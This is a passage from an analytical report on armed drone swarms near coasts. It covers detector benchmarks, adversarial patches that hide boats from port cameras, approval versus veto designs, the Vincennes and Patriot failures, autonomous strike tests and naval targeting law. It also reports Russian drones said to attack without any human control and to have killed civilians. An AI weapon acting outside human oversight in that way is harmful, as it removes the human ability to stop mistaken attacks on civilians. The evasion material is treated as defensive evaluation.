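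Ahmed and Frémont used the method in a simulation in which three drones tracked five floating containers. The method guards against false certainty about where an object is, but it cannot detect when every drone has mislabeled it. A simple safeguard for labels is to record which drone made each original observation and count that observation only once.

### How well machines recognise objects at sea

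*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the workshop's public contests, which give some idea of real performance. One contest required software to find obstacles such as boats, buoys and swimmers while processing at least 30 images per second on a small onboard computer. For moving obstacles, the winner had a precision of 62.6 percent and a recall of 69.7 percent, which means that more than a third of its reports were false and it missed about three in ten of the real obstacles. No entry beat the previous year's winner on the main score.

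Slower software can be more accurate. A contest using thermal images scored entries from 0 to 1 on how well they found objects and drew tight boxes around them. The winner scored 0.487, compared with 0.314 for the organisers' basic detector. When looser boxes were accepted, which might be enough to direct a drone towards a boat, the winner scored 0.827. All three top entries combined several models, which supports the case for variety. But the winner's six models took two to three minutes per image on a powerful data-centre processor, which is too slow for a drone closing on a boat. The basic detector handled about 32 images per second.

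Darkness reduced performance the most. Another contest provided colour and thermal images and laser distance measurements, and scored how well the area that software marked as a moving obstacle overlapped with the real one. The winner's overlap fell from 78.8 percent by day to 35.4 percent at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70.3 to 7.4 percent. Extra sensors therefore do not guarantee good night vision. These contests were also easier than a landing would be, because no entry had to distinguish an armed boat from an unarmed one.

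### New waters and unfamiliar ships

Software often performs much worse on images from a different sensor. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained programs to separate cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats in radar images from one satellite, then tested them on images from another. One program recognised 99.8 percent of the cargo ships but none of the tankers or fishing boats. Its overall accuracy was still 64.5 percent, the same as if it had labelled every ship "cargo", because about that share of the test ships were cargo ships.

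Awais and colleagues also removed one ship type from the training data to test whether the programs would recognise it as unfamiliar. When the missing type was fishing boats, a common measure of confidence tended to be higher for the unfamiliar boats than for the known types on one set of images. Measuring how far an image lay from the training examples was a better way to detect unfamiliar ships, but its success varied widely with the ship type and data. Low confidence therefore won't reliably reveal a local boat that a swarm's designers never considered.

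Infrared cameras can have the same difficulty. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), 3 percent of a detector's reports were false when the test images were like those in its training data. For a detector trained on other data, the share of false reports on the same test images reached 76 percent. The targets were aerial drones, so the figures do not apply directly to boats, but a landing force would face the same problem if it trained its software on images from one camera and used a different camera in combat.

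### Patches and disguises

Reifschneider tested ways to deceive port security cameras. The detectors found undisguised hostile drone boats 91 to 96 percent of the time. Reifschneider then edited images of the hulls to add patches with patterns calculated to confuse the detectors. The patches hid boats in up to 29 percent of attempts, and severe glare and spray raised the miss rate by as much as 22 percentage points. But none of 420 attempts changed a hostile boat's label to a harmless one. *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) found patches less effective on ships than on everyday objects, probably because a patch covers only a small part of a ship. Neither study tried printed patches on real vessels.

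An attacker can physically disguise a boat without knowing anything about the software that classifies it. To catch disguised boats, Reifschneider compared the camera's label with the boat's movement and flagged any boat that travelled, or closed on the port, faster than its supposed type normally would. The test combined recorded civilian tracks with simulated attacks. For boats posing as pleasure craft, the check on closing speed caught 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots that began within four nautical miles. A boat that curved towards the port at 20 knots, always steering 60 degrees off the direct line, set off an alarm only 27 percent of the time.

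The combined speed checks wrongly flagged 4.9 percent of all civilian approaches but 12.3 percent of those by pleasure craft. If all 190 harmless contacts in the bay were pleasure craft and were flagged at that higher rate, the swarm would produce about 23 false alarms. The limits also had to suit the type of vessel. When Reifschneider applied one closing-speed limit to every type, the software flagged 12 of 151 ferry approaches.

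### What civilian tests can show about combat

Civilian tests are good at revealing weaknesses that will also appear in war. Darkness, small targets and unfamiliar cameras will cause errors for the same reasons, and smoke and damaged sensors will add to them. A design that fails to find swimmers in a public contest needs strong evidence of its reliability before anyone depends on it around evacuees.

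The error rates do not transfer to combat, because a real bay has its own mix of boats and an enemy will change tactics after learning what the swarm looks for. Hostile examples are also scarce, which leaves wide uncertainty about rare errors. Reifschneider had 261 images of drone boats and used one week of US ship-tracking data in place of radar.

Military systems may perform better or worse than public ones. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, reports that the project gathered hundreds of thousands of inputs from sources including port cameras, warships, buoys and dhows (traditional sailing boats). Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, cites Manson's account of a US aerial drone that can pick out a moving maritime target and fire at it. Neither source gives an error rate to compare with the public results.

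### Could machines do better than tired or frightened people?

People are far from perfect at this work. In an experiment that Reifschneider cites, two-thirds of operators watching simulated security cameras missed a conspicuous event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Software does not get bored during a night watch. An uncrewed drone can also move closer to inspect a boat that a frightened sailor might fire on, because it has no crew aboard to protect.

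Human errors are also less uniform than a swarm's. One exhausted lookout may mistake a fishing boat for an attacker, but a faulty update could make every drone in a fleet do so on the same day. People can also draw on context missing from the training data, such as knowing that families are fleeing a nearby town.

Few published figures help answer this question. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a US targeting platform that combines machine labels with other intelligence. It cites an assessment that about 20 people using the platform matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That is evidence of speed and saved labour, but CSIS gives no figure for how often the labels are correct, and people still review them.

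A fair comparison would have people and software identify the same boats, with the same sensors and time limit. Hostile boats would be as rare as planners expect, and the trials would include darkness, disguises, surrendering crews and operators who had already worked a long shift. Researchers would count both false alarms and misses, since people and software can each reduce one by accepting more of the other. They would also test people working with the software. If the two make different mistakes, together they could be more accurate than either alone, especially if the person judges each boat before seeing the software's label.

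## Should a person approve each attack or only be able to stop it?

An armed swarm near a coast needs a rule for boats that its software has labelled as targets but nobody has had time to check. The swarm leaves those boats alone if a person must approve each attack (human in the loop), but attacks them if a person can only stop attacks (human on the loop).

### Twelve boats in 162 seconds

Suppose twelve boats are heading for a landing force at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second. The swarm's software labels all of them as armed when they are three kilometres away, and the drones must attack before the boats come within 500 metres of the ships. The boats take about 162 seconds to cover the 2,500 metres between those two points. In that time, a person who needs 20 seconds to examine each boat can examine eight of the twelve.

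If the person judges those eight boats the same way under both designs, the result for them is the same. The other four get through if each attack needs approval, but if the person has only a veto, the swarm attacks all four without human review.

The cost of each rule depends on who is in the boats. Suppose some are attackers and the rest carry evacuees. The person examines them in random order and never makes a mistake, and every attack succeeds. The average results are:

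| Boats | Design | Attackers that get through | Evacuee boats attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 attackers, 3 with evacuees | Approval | 3 | 0 |
| 9 attackers, 3 with evacuees | Veto | 0 | 1 |
| 3 attackers, 9 with evacuees | Approval | 1 | 0 |
| 3 attackers, 9 with evacuees | Veto | 0 | 3 |

A commander choosing whether a person should approve each attack or only be able to stop it would want to know the mix of boats, but the person at the screen is trying to find that out.

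The table's figures for the veto are a best case because they assume that the drones wait as long as they can before attacking. If the drones attacked as soon as the software labelled a boat, the person might not have time to examine any. Drones also need time to reach their targets. If that takes 30 seconds, the last decision has to be made within 132 seconds, and the person can examine only six boats.

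A second operator would remove most of the difference between the two designs, because two people could examine six boats each in 120 seconds. Detecting the boats at 4.2 kilometres would have the same effect, because one person would then have the 240 seconds needed to examine all twelve. The designs would then differ mainly when an operator froze or could not decide, since doing nothing spares a boat if a person must approve each attack but destroys it if a person can only stop the attack. A lone operator could also rush, spending 13.5 seconds on each boat, but automation bias would then make it easier to approve whatever the software proposed.

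### What the drones do when the link breaks

Now suppose the radio link fails after 60 seconds. The person has examined three boats and approved attacks on all three, but the drones have not yet struck. The other nine boats are about 2.1 kilometres from the ships. The designer must have chosen in advance what the drones do next:

- **Abort:** the drones lock their weapons and leave. All twelve boats get through, including the three the person approved as targets.
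- **Hold:** the drones follow the boats with their weapons locked and wait for the link to return. If it returns after 40 seconds, the person has time to examine three more boats. If it stays down, all twelve get through.
- **Continue:** the drones carry on under their existing orders. If each attack needs approval, they strike the three approved boats and no others. If the person has only a veto, they attack all twelve, and nobody can stop them.

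A human on the loop can stop an attack only while the communications link works. If the link breaks, the human is out of the loop unless the drones abort or hold. An enemy can break the link by jamming it.

Letting drones finish only the attacks a person has approved is a compromise that resembles practice in Ukraine. According to Turing Post's *What is Defense AI?*, operators there approve a target and software then takes over for the final attack run. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes the equipment as small modules, sometimes with their own cameras, that fit drones or the gun turrets of ground vehicles. The drone can then hit the chosen target even if it loses its link during the final run, but without the link nobody can call it back if the target's crew surrenders.

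The US Navy has planned a stricter rule for its large uncrewed ships. Osborn, a defence writer, quotes a Congressional Research Service report as saying that the ships' weapons will not activate without an operator off the ship. The same report allows "on-the-loop" operation, meaning that the vessel works autonomously and prompts an operator to act. A ship could therefore navigate with a person on the loop but still need one in the loop to fire. Under this rule, a ship that lost its link to the operator could not start a new attack.

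Russia appears to have built a drone, the V2U, whose attacks an operator can neither approve nor stop after launch. Ukrainian analysts found that V2U drones lacked the communications parts an operator would need to control them, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used this fully autonomous system in combat and has kept using it despite civilian casualties. The drones also seem to coordinate in groups by recognising each other's markings, which needs no radio.

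On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that artificial intelligence made the final choice of target. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that they found a small Nvidia computer and readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. This is good evidence that the drone could recognise objects, but recognition software can also assist an operator, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The deaths may have resulted from the crash rather than from a mistaken choice of target.

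### A mistaken approval aboard the USS *Vincennes*

A person who must approve each attack can still approve the wrong one. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers ordered the missile launch after his crew told him that the aircraft was behaving like an attacking fighter.

The official inquiry was Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the inquiry found the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's computerised combat system. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded it was descending at the speed of a fighter.

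Part of the confusion came from a reused track number. The ship had first tracked the airliner as contact 4474, but the computer later merged that track with one from another ship and adopted the other ship's number. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* notes that this information was accurate but described the jet.

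The captain of the nearby USS *Sides* had judged the contact to be an airliner. He assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had better information, so he did not pass his judgment on, and the captain of the *Vincennes* approved the attack without hearing it.

A swarm could repeat the error with the twelve boats. If a person approves an attack on contact 7 and the software then gives that number to a fishing boat, the approval could transfer to the fishing boat. The approval should include the picture and position of the boat the person examined, and lapse if the software renumbers or merges that boat's track.

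### Patriot missiles and the failure of the veto

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises the attack, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Army psychologist John Hawley traces part of the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's rules came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been a threat. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an attack.

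In the Tornado case, Patriot classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. FlightGlobal reports that the battery was cut off from other units because parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf. Energy Daily, summarising the Royal Air Force's findings, adds that the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification signals used by all coalition aircraft. Its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also too general. Hawley's account implies that the battery was in automatic mode, but FlightGlobal says its newly trained operators fired in perceived self-defence. The case is therefore better evidence of what can happen to an isolated crew than of a veto failing on its own.

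The F-18 case is clearer. After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second look before each attack, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own sensor and found the F-18 instead.

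Commanders had effectively added an approval step to a veto system, but the officer did not know or had forgotten that readying a launcher would fire it. A swarm could make such a mistake easier, because some drones might be waiting for approval while others were free to attack. The operator's display would have to make that difference obvious.

Patriot's operators could still abort a missile in flight. An Army board decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort, but Hawley calls that judgment hindsight. He thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening at the right moment. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

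The crews' training made this worse. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of all aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It noted that Patriot had engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights for each missile. Even a very small error rate could therefore cause an attack on a friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

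Patriot's record also contains the best evidence for automation. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request authorisation, so the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

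### Speed, jamming and the force's own survival

The case for giving a person only a veto is strongest against fast weapons. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would cover 2,500 metres in about eight seconds, too little time for a person to examine it. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that a person cannot directly approve each step of an attack on a ballistic missile. Osborn makes the same argument about hypersonic missiles and swarms of small explosive drones.

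The argument is much weaker when the targets are boats. A person has time to examine most of the twelve boats, and a force can gain more time by placing its sensors further out. The argument is weaker still for a gun position on the shore, which will probably still be there 20 seconds later.

Some worry that an enemy who does not wait for approval will win. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that US military leaders insist people will make the final decision to strike, while rivals such as China and Russia are willing to leave it to AI. (A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.) This difference matters where seconds decide who fires first, but an enemy's willingness to attack boats that no one has checked does not make one's own software more accurate.

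Jamming is another reason to reduce human involvement, because it can defeat a swarm that always aborts when it loses contact. One answer is for the operator to approve targets early, so that the link has to last only long enough to see and approve them. In a live-fire demonstration in Florida, one operator authorised strikes on three targets while software handled navigation, formation and guidance, according to the company Auterion, as reported in Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Early approval doesn't cover boats that appear after the link fails, so the commander must accept either that the swarm will miss some attackers or that it will attack boats no person has examined.

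A commander also has a duty to protect the people in the landing craft. Letting four possible attackers through to spare evacuees who may not exist could lead to many deaths. But the ships may still be able to turn away or use their own guns. Relying on a veto can also endanger the force it is meant to protect, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. Here, the twelve contacts might include the force's own landing craft returning for more troops.

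### Civilian risk and escalation

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces bringing AI into decisions about targets, force and civilian harm. A label such as "armed boat" covers only part of the decision about the target. Someone who examines the boat can also notice that a ferry is passing behind it, or that a warning shot might be enough. When the swarm attacks four boats by default, it leaves out any of these judgements that nobody built into its software.

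People can get these judgements wrong too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did, and software can help them. Some targeting experts have suggested automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review. In the bay, a program could warn an operator that an approved target is following a scheduled ferry's route. This would give the operator an extra reason to stop, and a person would still have to approve each attack.

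The designs also differ in how easily they could start or widen a war. Suppose the twelve boats belong to a neutral country's coastguard. If a person must approve each attack, the unexamined boats get through, and the two governments still have time to talk. If a person can only veto attacks, the swarm might sink four of the boats before anyone knew whose they were. If the coastguard had a swarm of its own, the two swarms could exchange attacks faster than either government could stop them.

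Holding fire may also fail to prevent escalation, because an attacker that gets through might sink a crewed ship. People can start a crisis too, not only machines. The crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian boats, although the United States and Iran were not formally at war.

### Defending a ship and attacking an inhabited coast

Much of the disagreement comes from treating missile defence as the same task as other attacks. A ship under missile attack cannot choose when to fight, and holding fire may mean losing the ship. A missile has no crew and cannot surrender. If the ship is also far from civilian traffic, a veto is reasonable, because a person can switch the system on when an attack is likely and off when aircraft or other ships come near.

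A force attacking an inhabited coast can usually delay a strike, send another drone for a better look or leave a doubtful target alone. Near houses and a harbour, more of the unexamined contacts will be civilians. Waiting with drones also puts machines at risk instead of a crew. Approval for each attack is therefore the better default here, and drones that lose contact with their operators should hold or abort.

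The twelve boats fall between these cases. The swarm is defending ships, but near a coast and against boats with people aboard. The *Vincennes* and Patriot crews also believed they were defending against an attack, so calling a task "defensive" is not enough to justify relying on a veto. The choice depends on whether there is time to check and how likely an unchecked contact is to be harmless.

### The US targeting doctrine of April 2026

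In April 2026 the US military approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, its procedures for deciding what to attack. The military has not released the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's story. A new chapter describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

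The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But both statements are ambiguous. The doctrine's "action" could mean an attack or sending a drone to take another picture. The Pentagon's "critical operational decision" could mean approving one strike or approving a whole half-hour mission. If it means approving the mission, a human would be "in the loop" even if the swarm then attacked boats that nobody had examined.

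The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. Bloomberg reports that the doctrine acknowledges a need for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Anthropic, which provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the Pentagon because the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. So the doctrine is evidence of where US planners think targeting may go, but it does not show that US forces have already moved from approving attacks to monitoring them.

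### Bounded authorisation and the Swedish test

A commander can set different rules for different unchecked boats by giving a bounded authorisation, which approves only some attacks in advance. Suppose the commander has approved attacks for ten minutes on one known class of naval attack craft within three kilometres of the ships. If two of the four boats that nobody has time to examine match that class, the swarm may attack those two and must let the others through.

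Approving a class of targets in advance works under jamming and lets a person decide at a calmer moment. But the swarm still relies on software to recognise the class, so it remains an autonomous weapon system. If the order covers "any armed boat in the bay tonight", its limits do little to restrain the swarm. A supervisor with a veto can add some protection while the link works.

In September 2026 several outlets reported a Swedish test of something close to this design. BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, a loitering munition (a weapon that searches an area before it attacks), and the start-up Scaleout Systems provided the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person started the system by pressing a button. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important object it had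 found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

People had still set the drone's limits. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that it relied on a human-drawn map, and Tom's Hardware reports that people had set the mission's parameters to engage that type of vehicle. A pilot stood by to take over. Amir describes a continuous connection to the drone, while Tom's Hardware reports that the mission did not need communications. Both can be true if the link was available but the drone did not use it. In that case, the test showed that the software could choose a target on board, but not how the drone would behave if a pilot tried to stop it while the link was jammed.

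Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* describes the selection as based on mission requirements and live sensor data. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) gives more detail about a similar winter test. In that test, software scored every detected object by factors such as its type, number of sightings and detection confidence. If a higher-scoring target appeared during the mission, the drone could switch to it without asking an operator.

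People who authorise such a mission are therefore approving a scoring rule, and they may not foresee what it will select. Among the twelve boats, a rule that rewards clear and repeated sightings might favour a slow fishing boat over a fast attacker half hidden by spray. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but that figure does not measure how often the drone would choose the wrong target. Tom's Hardware notes that NATO has not ordered the system and that nobody has used it in combat. The published results also concern one drone over snow, so they provide little evidence about a swarm in a busy bay.

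### When does advance approval go stale?

An approval to attack should have a time limit based on how soon any important fact behind it could change. The target will still be a warship the next day, but civilians can fill an empty stretch of water within minutes.

Suppose a drone has confirmed that no civilian boats are in the bay or within three kilometres of it. A fishing boat travelling at 10 knots could cover that distance in just under ten minutes, so any approval to attack based on that check should expire before then. At the same boat speed, a 30-minute approval would require a clear zone of more than nine kilometres, or patrol boats to close the entrance. A 30-knot ferry could cover the original three kilometres in just over three minutes, so the approval would have to be shorter where such ferries operate.

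Approval for a particular boat can become outdated even sooner. When Scaleout's drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit if it detects the target again with enough confidence. It stores the time of the last sighting, which a designer could use to set a time limit, but Scaleout does not specify one. After a minute, a boat travelling at 30 knots could be more than 900 metres from its last known position, anywhere in an area of about 2.7 square kilometres. If several similar boats are nearby, the drone may find a different boat from the one a person approved.

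An approval should end before its time runs out if, for example, the commander cancels the landing, the crew surrenders, or fog makes the boats harder to identify. A drone that has lost its link cannot receive a cancellation and can detect changes only with its own sensors, so the order should set a shorter time limit for drones that are out of contact. When that limit passes, they could keep searching and store their reports, but not attack.

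The geographical limit can fail too, because a drone without satellite navigation may misjudge its own position. Its permission to attack should end once the possible error in its position exceeds its distance from the edge of the approved area.

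## What does the law of armed conflict require at sea and on the beach?

A swarm can stay within its time and area limits and still carry out an unlawful attack. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to tell lawful targets from civilians (distinction), to take care to spare civilians (precautions in attack), and to hold back when they expect excessive civilian harm (proportionality). Near a coast, the details depend partly on whether the fighting could hurt people on land.

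### Treaty, custom and two naval manuals

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States and India are not, but they too must obey customary law, which consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Kraska notes in *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea* (2025) that the United States accepts much of the protocol as customary law.

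The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence". A swarm that defends ships against approaching boats is therefore attacking those boats. But Article 49(3) applies the protocol's rules on attacks to war at sea only when the fighting may affect civilians on land or when a force fires at targets on land. For fighting between ships far from shore, states rely on customary law and older treaties, and they disagree about what these require.

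Experts have tried to set out the naval rules in two non-binding manuals. Experts and officials from 24 countries worked on the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), which takes many of its targeting rules from the protocol. The US Naval War College published *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare, Second Edition* in 2025, and it often leaves commanders more freedom. Kraska helped write the Newport Manual, so he is a good guide to its position but can't judge it independently. Experts began updating the San Remo Manual in 2019, and the ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) described that work as still under way. No revised edition seems to have appeared since.

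### Distinction: is this boat a lawful target?

An attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A gunboat could meet both conditions at the start of a 30-minute authorisation and no longer meet the second after its crew has run it aground and fled.

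The United States uses a broader definition that includes objects contributing to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. A tanker carrying the enemy's oil exports might be a target under this definition but not under the protocol's. Kraska thinks the San Remo Manual was wrong to apply the narrower definition at sea, and the Newport Manual allows states to use the broader one. Allies that share a swarm could therefore need different target lists.

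The label "armed boat" doesn't match the San Remo Manual's rules for attacking either enemy or neutral merchant vessels. An enemy merchant vessel can become a target if its weapons could damage a warship, but not just because its crew keeps light weapons against pirates. Weapons alone never justify attacking a neutral merchant vessel. Software would have to judge what kind of weapons a boat carries and which country it belongs to, as well as whether it is armed.

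A mistaken attack does not automatically breach the principle of distinction. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that critics misunderstand the principle when they conclude that unreliable recognition makes autonomous weapons unlawful. The principle forbids making civilians the object of attack and carrying out indiscriminate attacks. A careful attacker who makes an honest mistake may have done neither. But a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate. A commander who knew that half of a swarm's alarms in a fishing harbour were false would find it hard to claim that the swarm was directed at enemy boats.

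A judgement about a target can remain valid after some changes to a swarm's plan but not others. If another drone with the same sensors takes over the attack on the same boat, the boat's status does not change. If the software adds another boat as a target, someone must already have made a judgement that covers it, for example by approving all vessels of a known naval class.

### Precautions: what could the attacker have checked?

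Article 57 of the protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also cancel or suspend the attack at any point before the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

For attacks at sea, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions" instead. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, quoted by Kraska, calls this standard "a little less far-reaching". The San Remo Manual requires all feasible precautions at sea too, while the Newport Manual keeps the "reasonable" standard. It is unclear how much the difference matters, because the United States has claimed that feasible precautions are the same as reasonable ones.

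Kraska's examples of reasonable precautions include radio warnings, diverting suspicious vessels, boarding them before using force, and postponing an attack when civilian craft unexpectedly appear. A swarm could make some of these precautions easier. A commander with 40 cheap drones can send one close to a doubtful boat, which a commander with a single crewed helicopter might reasonably refuse to do. As equipment improves, more precautions may become feasible and therefore required.

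Reassigning tasks among drones can undo a precaution as well as an approval. For example, a commander might choose a drone with a small explosive charge because a ferry is nearby. If a drone with a larger charge then takes over the task, the commander's choice no longer protects the ferry.

It is also unclear to whom the need to cancel must become apparent. A drone's camera might record children on a deck while the link is down, so no person sees them. The commander could then argue that the need had not become apparent to anyone. The better answer is that the commander could have foreseen this and taken the feasible precaution of programming the drone to break off in such cases.

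### Proportionality: would the harm be excessive?

An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander makes this comparison before the attack, using the information reasonably available, so an unexpectedly bad result does not prove a violation. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains.

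Kraska cites an incident in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war in which Israeli forces fighting Syrian missile boats sank two merchant ships anchored in the port of Latakia. The merchant ships were close to the missile boats, so the expected damage to them belonged in the proportionality calculation.

Whether civilians aboard the target count in the proportionality assessment is more disputed. Kraska holds that those aboard an enemy warship do not, because attackers at sea aim at the vessel. The San Remo Manual defines collateral casualties as harm to civilians or other protected persons, with no exception for those on board. Even on Kraska's view, extending the exception from warships to a fishing boat with a machine gun and a family aboard would be a large step.

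Both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage can change while a swarm is operating. Software might detect that more civilians have entered the bay and raise its estimate of the harm, but it is less likely to detect that the advantage has shrunk. If the landing force has turned back, sinking another boat may achieve almost nothing, and a strike that was proportionate ten minutes earlier could now be unlawful.

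### Does one order mean one attack?

Suppose six drones strike three boats in the bay, two drones to each boat, and two of the boats are side by side. The legal scholar Kwik distinguishes four ways of counting, which Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* summarises. Applied to the bay, they give four different answers:

| Scope | What counts as one attack | Attacks in the bay |
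|---|---|---|
| Shot | Each individual strike | 6 |
| Single | All strikes on the same target | 3 |
| Group | Strikes on a small group of targets | 2 |
| Signature | All strikes on targets with a shared characteristic | 1 |

Whether an order counts as one attack or several affects how often someone must assess proportionality and what goes into each assessment. Suppose a commander gives an order and expects it to sink ten boats. Nine are in open water, where no civilians would die. The tenth is moored beside a ferry, and striking it would probably kill 12 passengers. If each strike is a separate attack, 12 deaths would very likely be excessive for sinking one moored boat. If the whole order is one attack, the commander can weigh the 12 deaths against sinking all ten boats and might call that proportionate.

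Counting the order as one attack would not necessarily make the tenth strike lawful. The duty to take precautions would still require the commander to leave out the moored boat if feasible. Article 51 of the protocol also forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single objective.

Assessing each strike separately can also understate the military advantage. Sinking one boat may achieve little if nine others reach the landing craft, because most of the military value comes from stopping all ten. The San Remo Manual therefore compares the harm with the advantage expected from "the attack as a whole".

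A single proportionality assessment before launch has to rest on a forecast. Pollard (2024), in *Regulating armed swarms under international law*, argues that if proportionality is judged at the moment of authorisation, a significant number of autonomous swarm deployments would breach the rule. This is persuasive for a busy harbour, where a commander can hardly predict who will be near each target, but much less so for a bay that patrol boats have emptied and closed. A cautious commander would assess the whole order before launch and require a new assessment for any strike likely to cause more harm than originally forecast.

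### Fishing boats, ferries, hospital ships and neutral shipping

The San Remo Manual exempts several kinds of enemy vessel from attack, including some that a swarm is likely to meet near a beach:

- hospital ships, small coastal rescue craft and other medical transports;
- passenger vessels that are carrying only civilian passengers;
- small coastal fishing boats and small boats engaged in local trade;
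- vessels that have surrendered, lifeboats and life rafts.

These vessels must keep to their normal, innocent work, submit to inspection when required, and move or stop when ordered. They can lose their protection if they help the enemy. In May 2008, fishing boats of China's maritime militia passed ammunition and fuel to two warships near Zhejiang Province, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *The Law of Naval Warfare and China's Maritime Militia*. Many militia boats can also track ships and report their positions. In wartime, either activity could make a fishing boat a target.

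An attacker still may not sink an exempt boat as soon as it breaks a condition of its exemption. The San Remo Manual allows an attack only if the attacker cannot feasibly divert or capture the boat and has no other way to control it. The breach must be serious enough that the attacker can reasonably consider the boat a military objective, and the collateral harm must not be disproportionate. If it is unclear whether an exempt boat is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A swarm that attacks whenever "armed boat" scores even slightly higher than "fishing boat" does not apply this presumption.

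An explosive drone cannot capture a fishing boat, but the landing force may have a crewed boat that can. Whether capture is feasible should therefore depend on what the whole force can do, not just the swarm. Hospital ships have further protection. An attacker must first warn the ship, give it a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and find that it has ignored the warning. Even then, an attack is a last resort. The simplest rule would be to bar swarms from attacking hospital ships at all.

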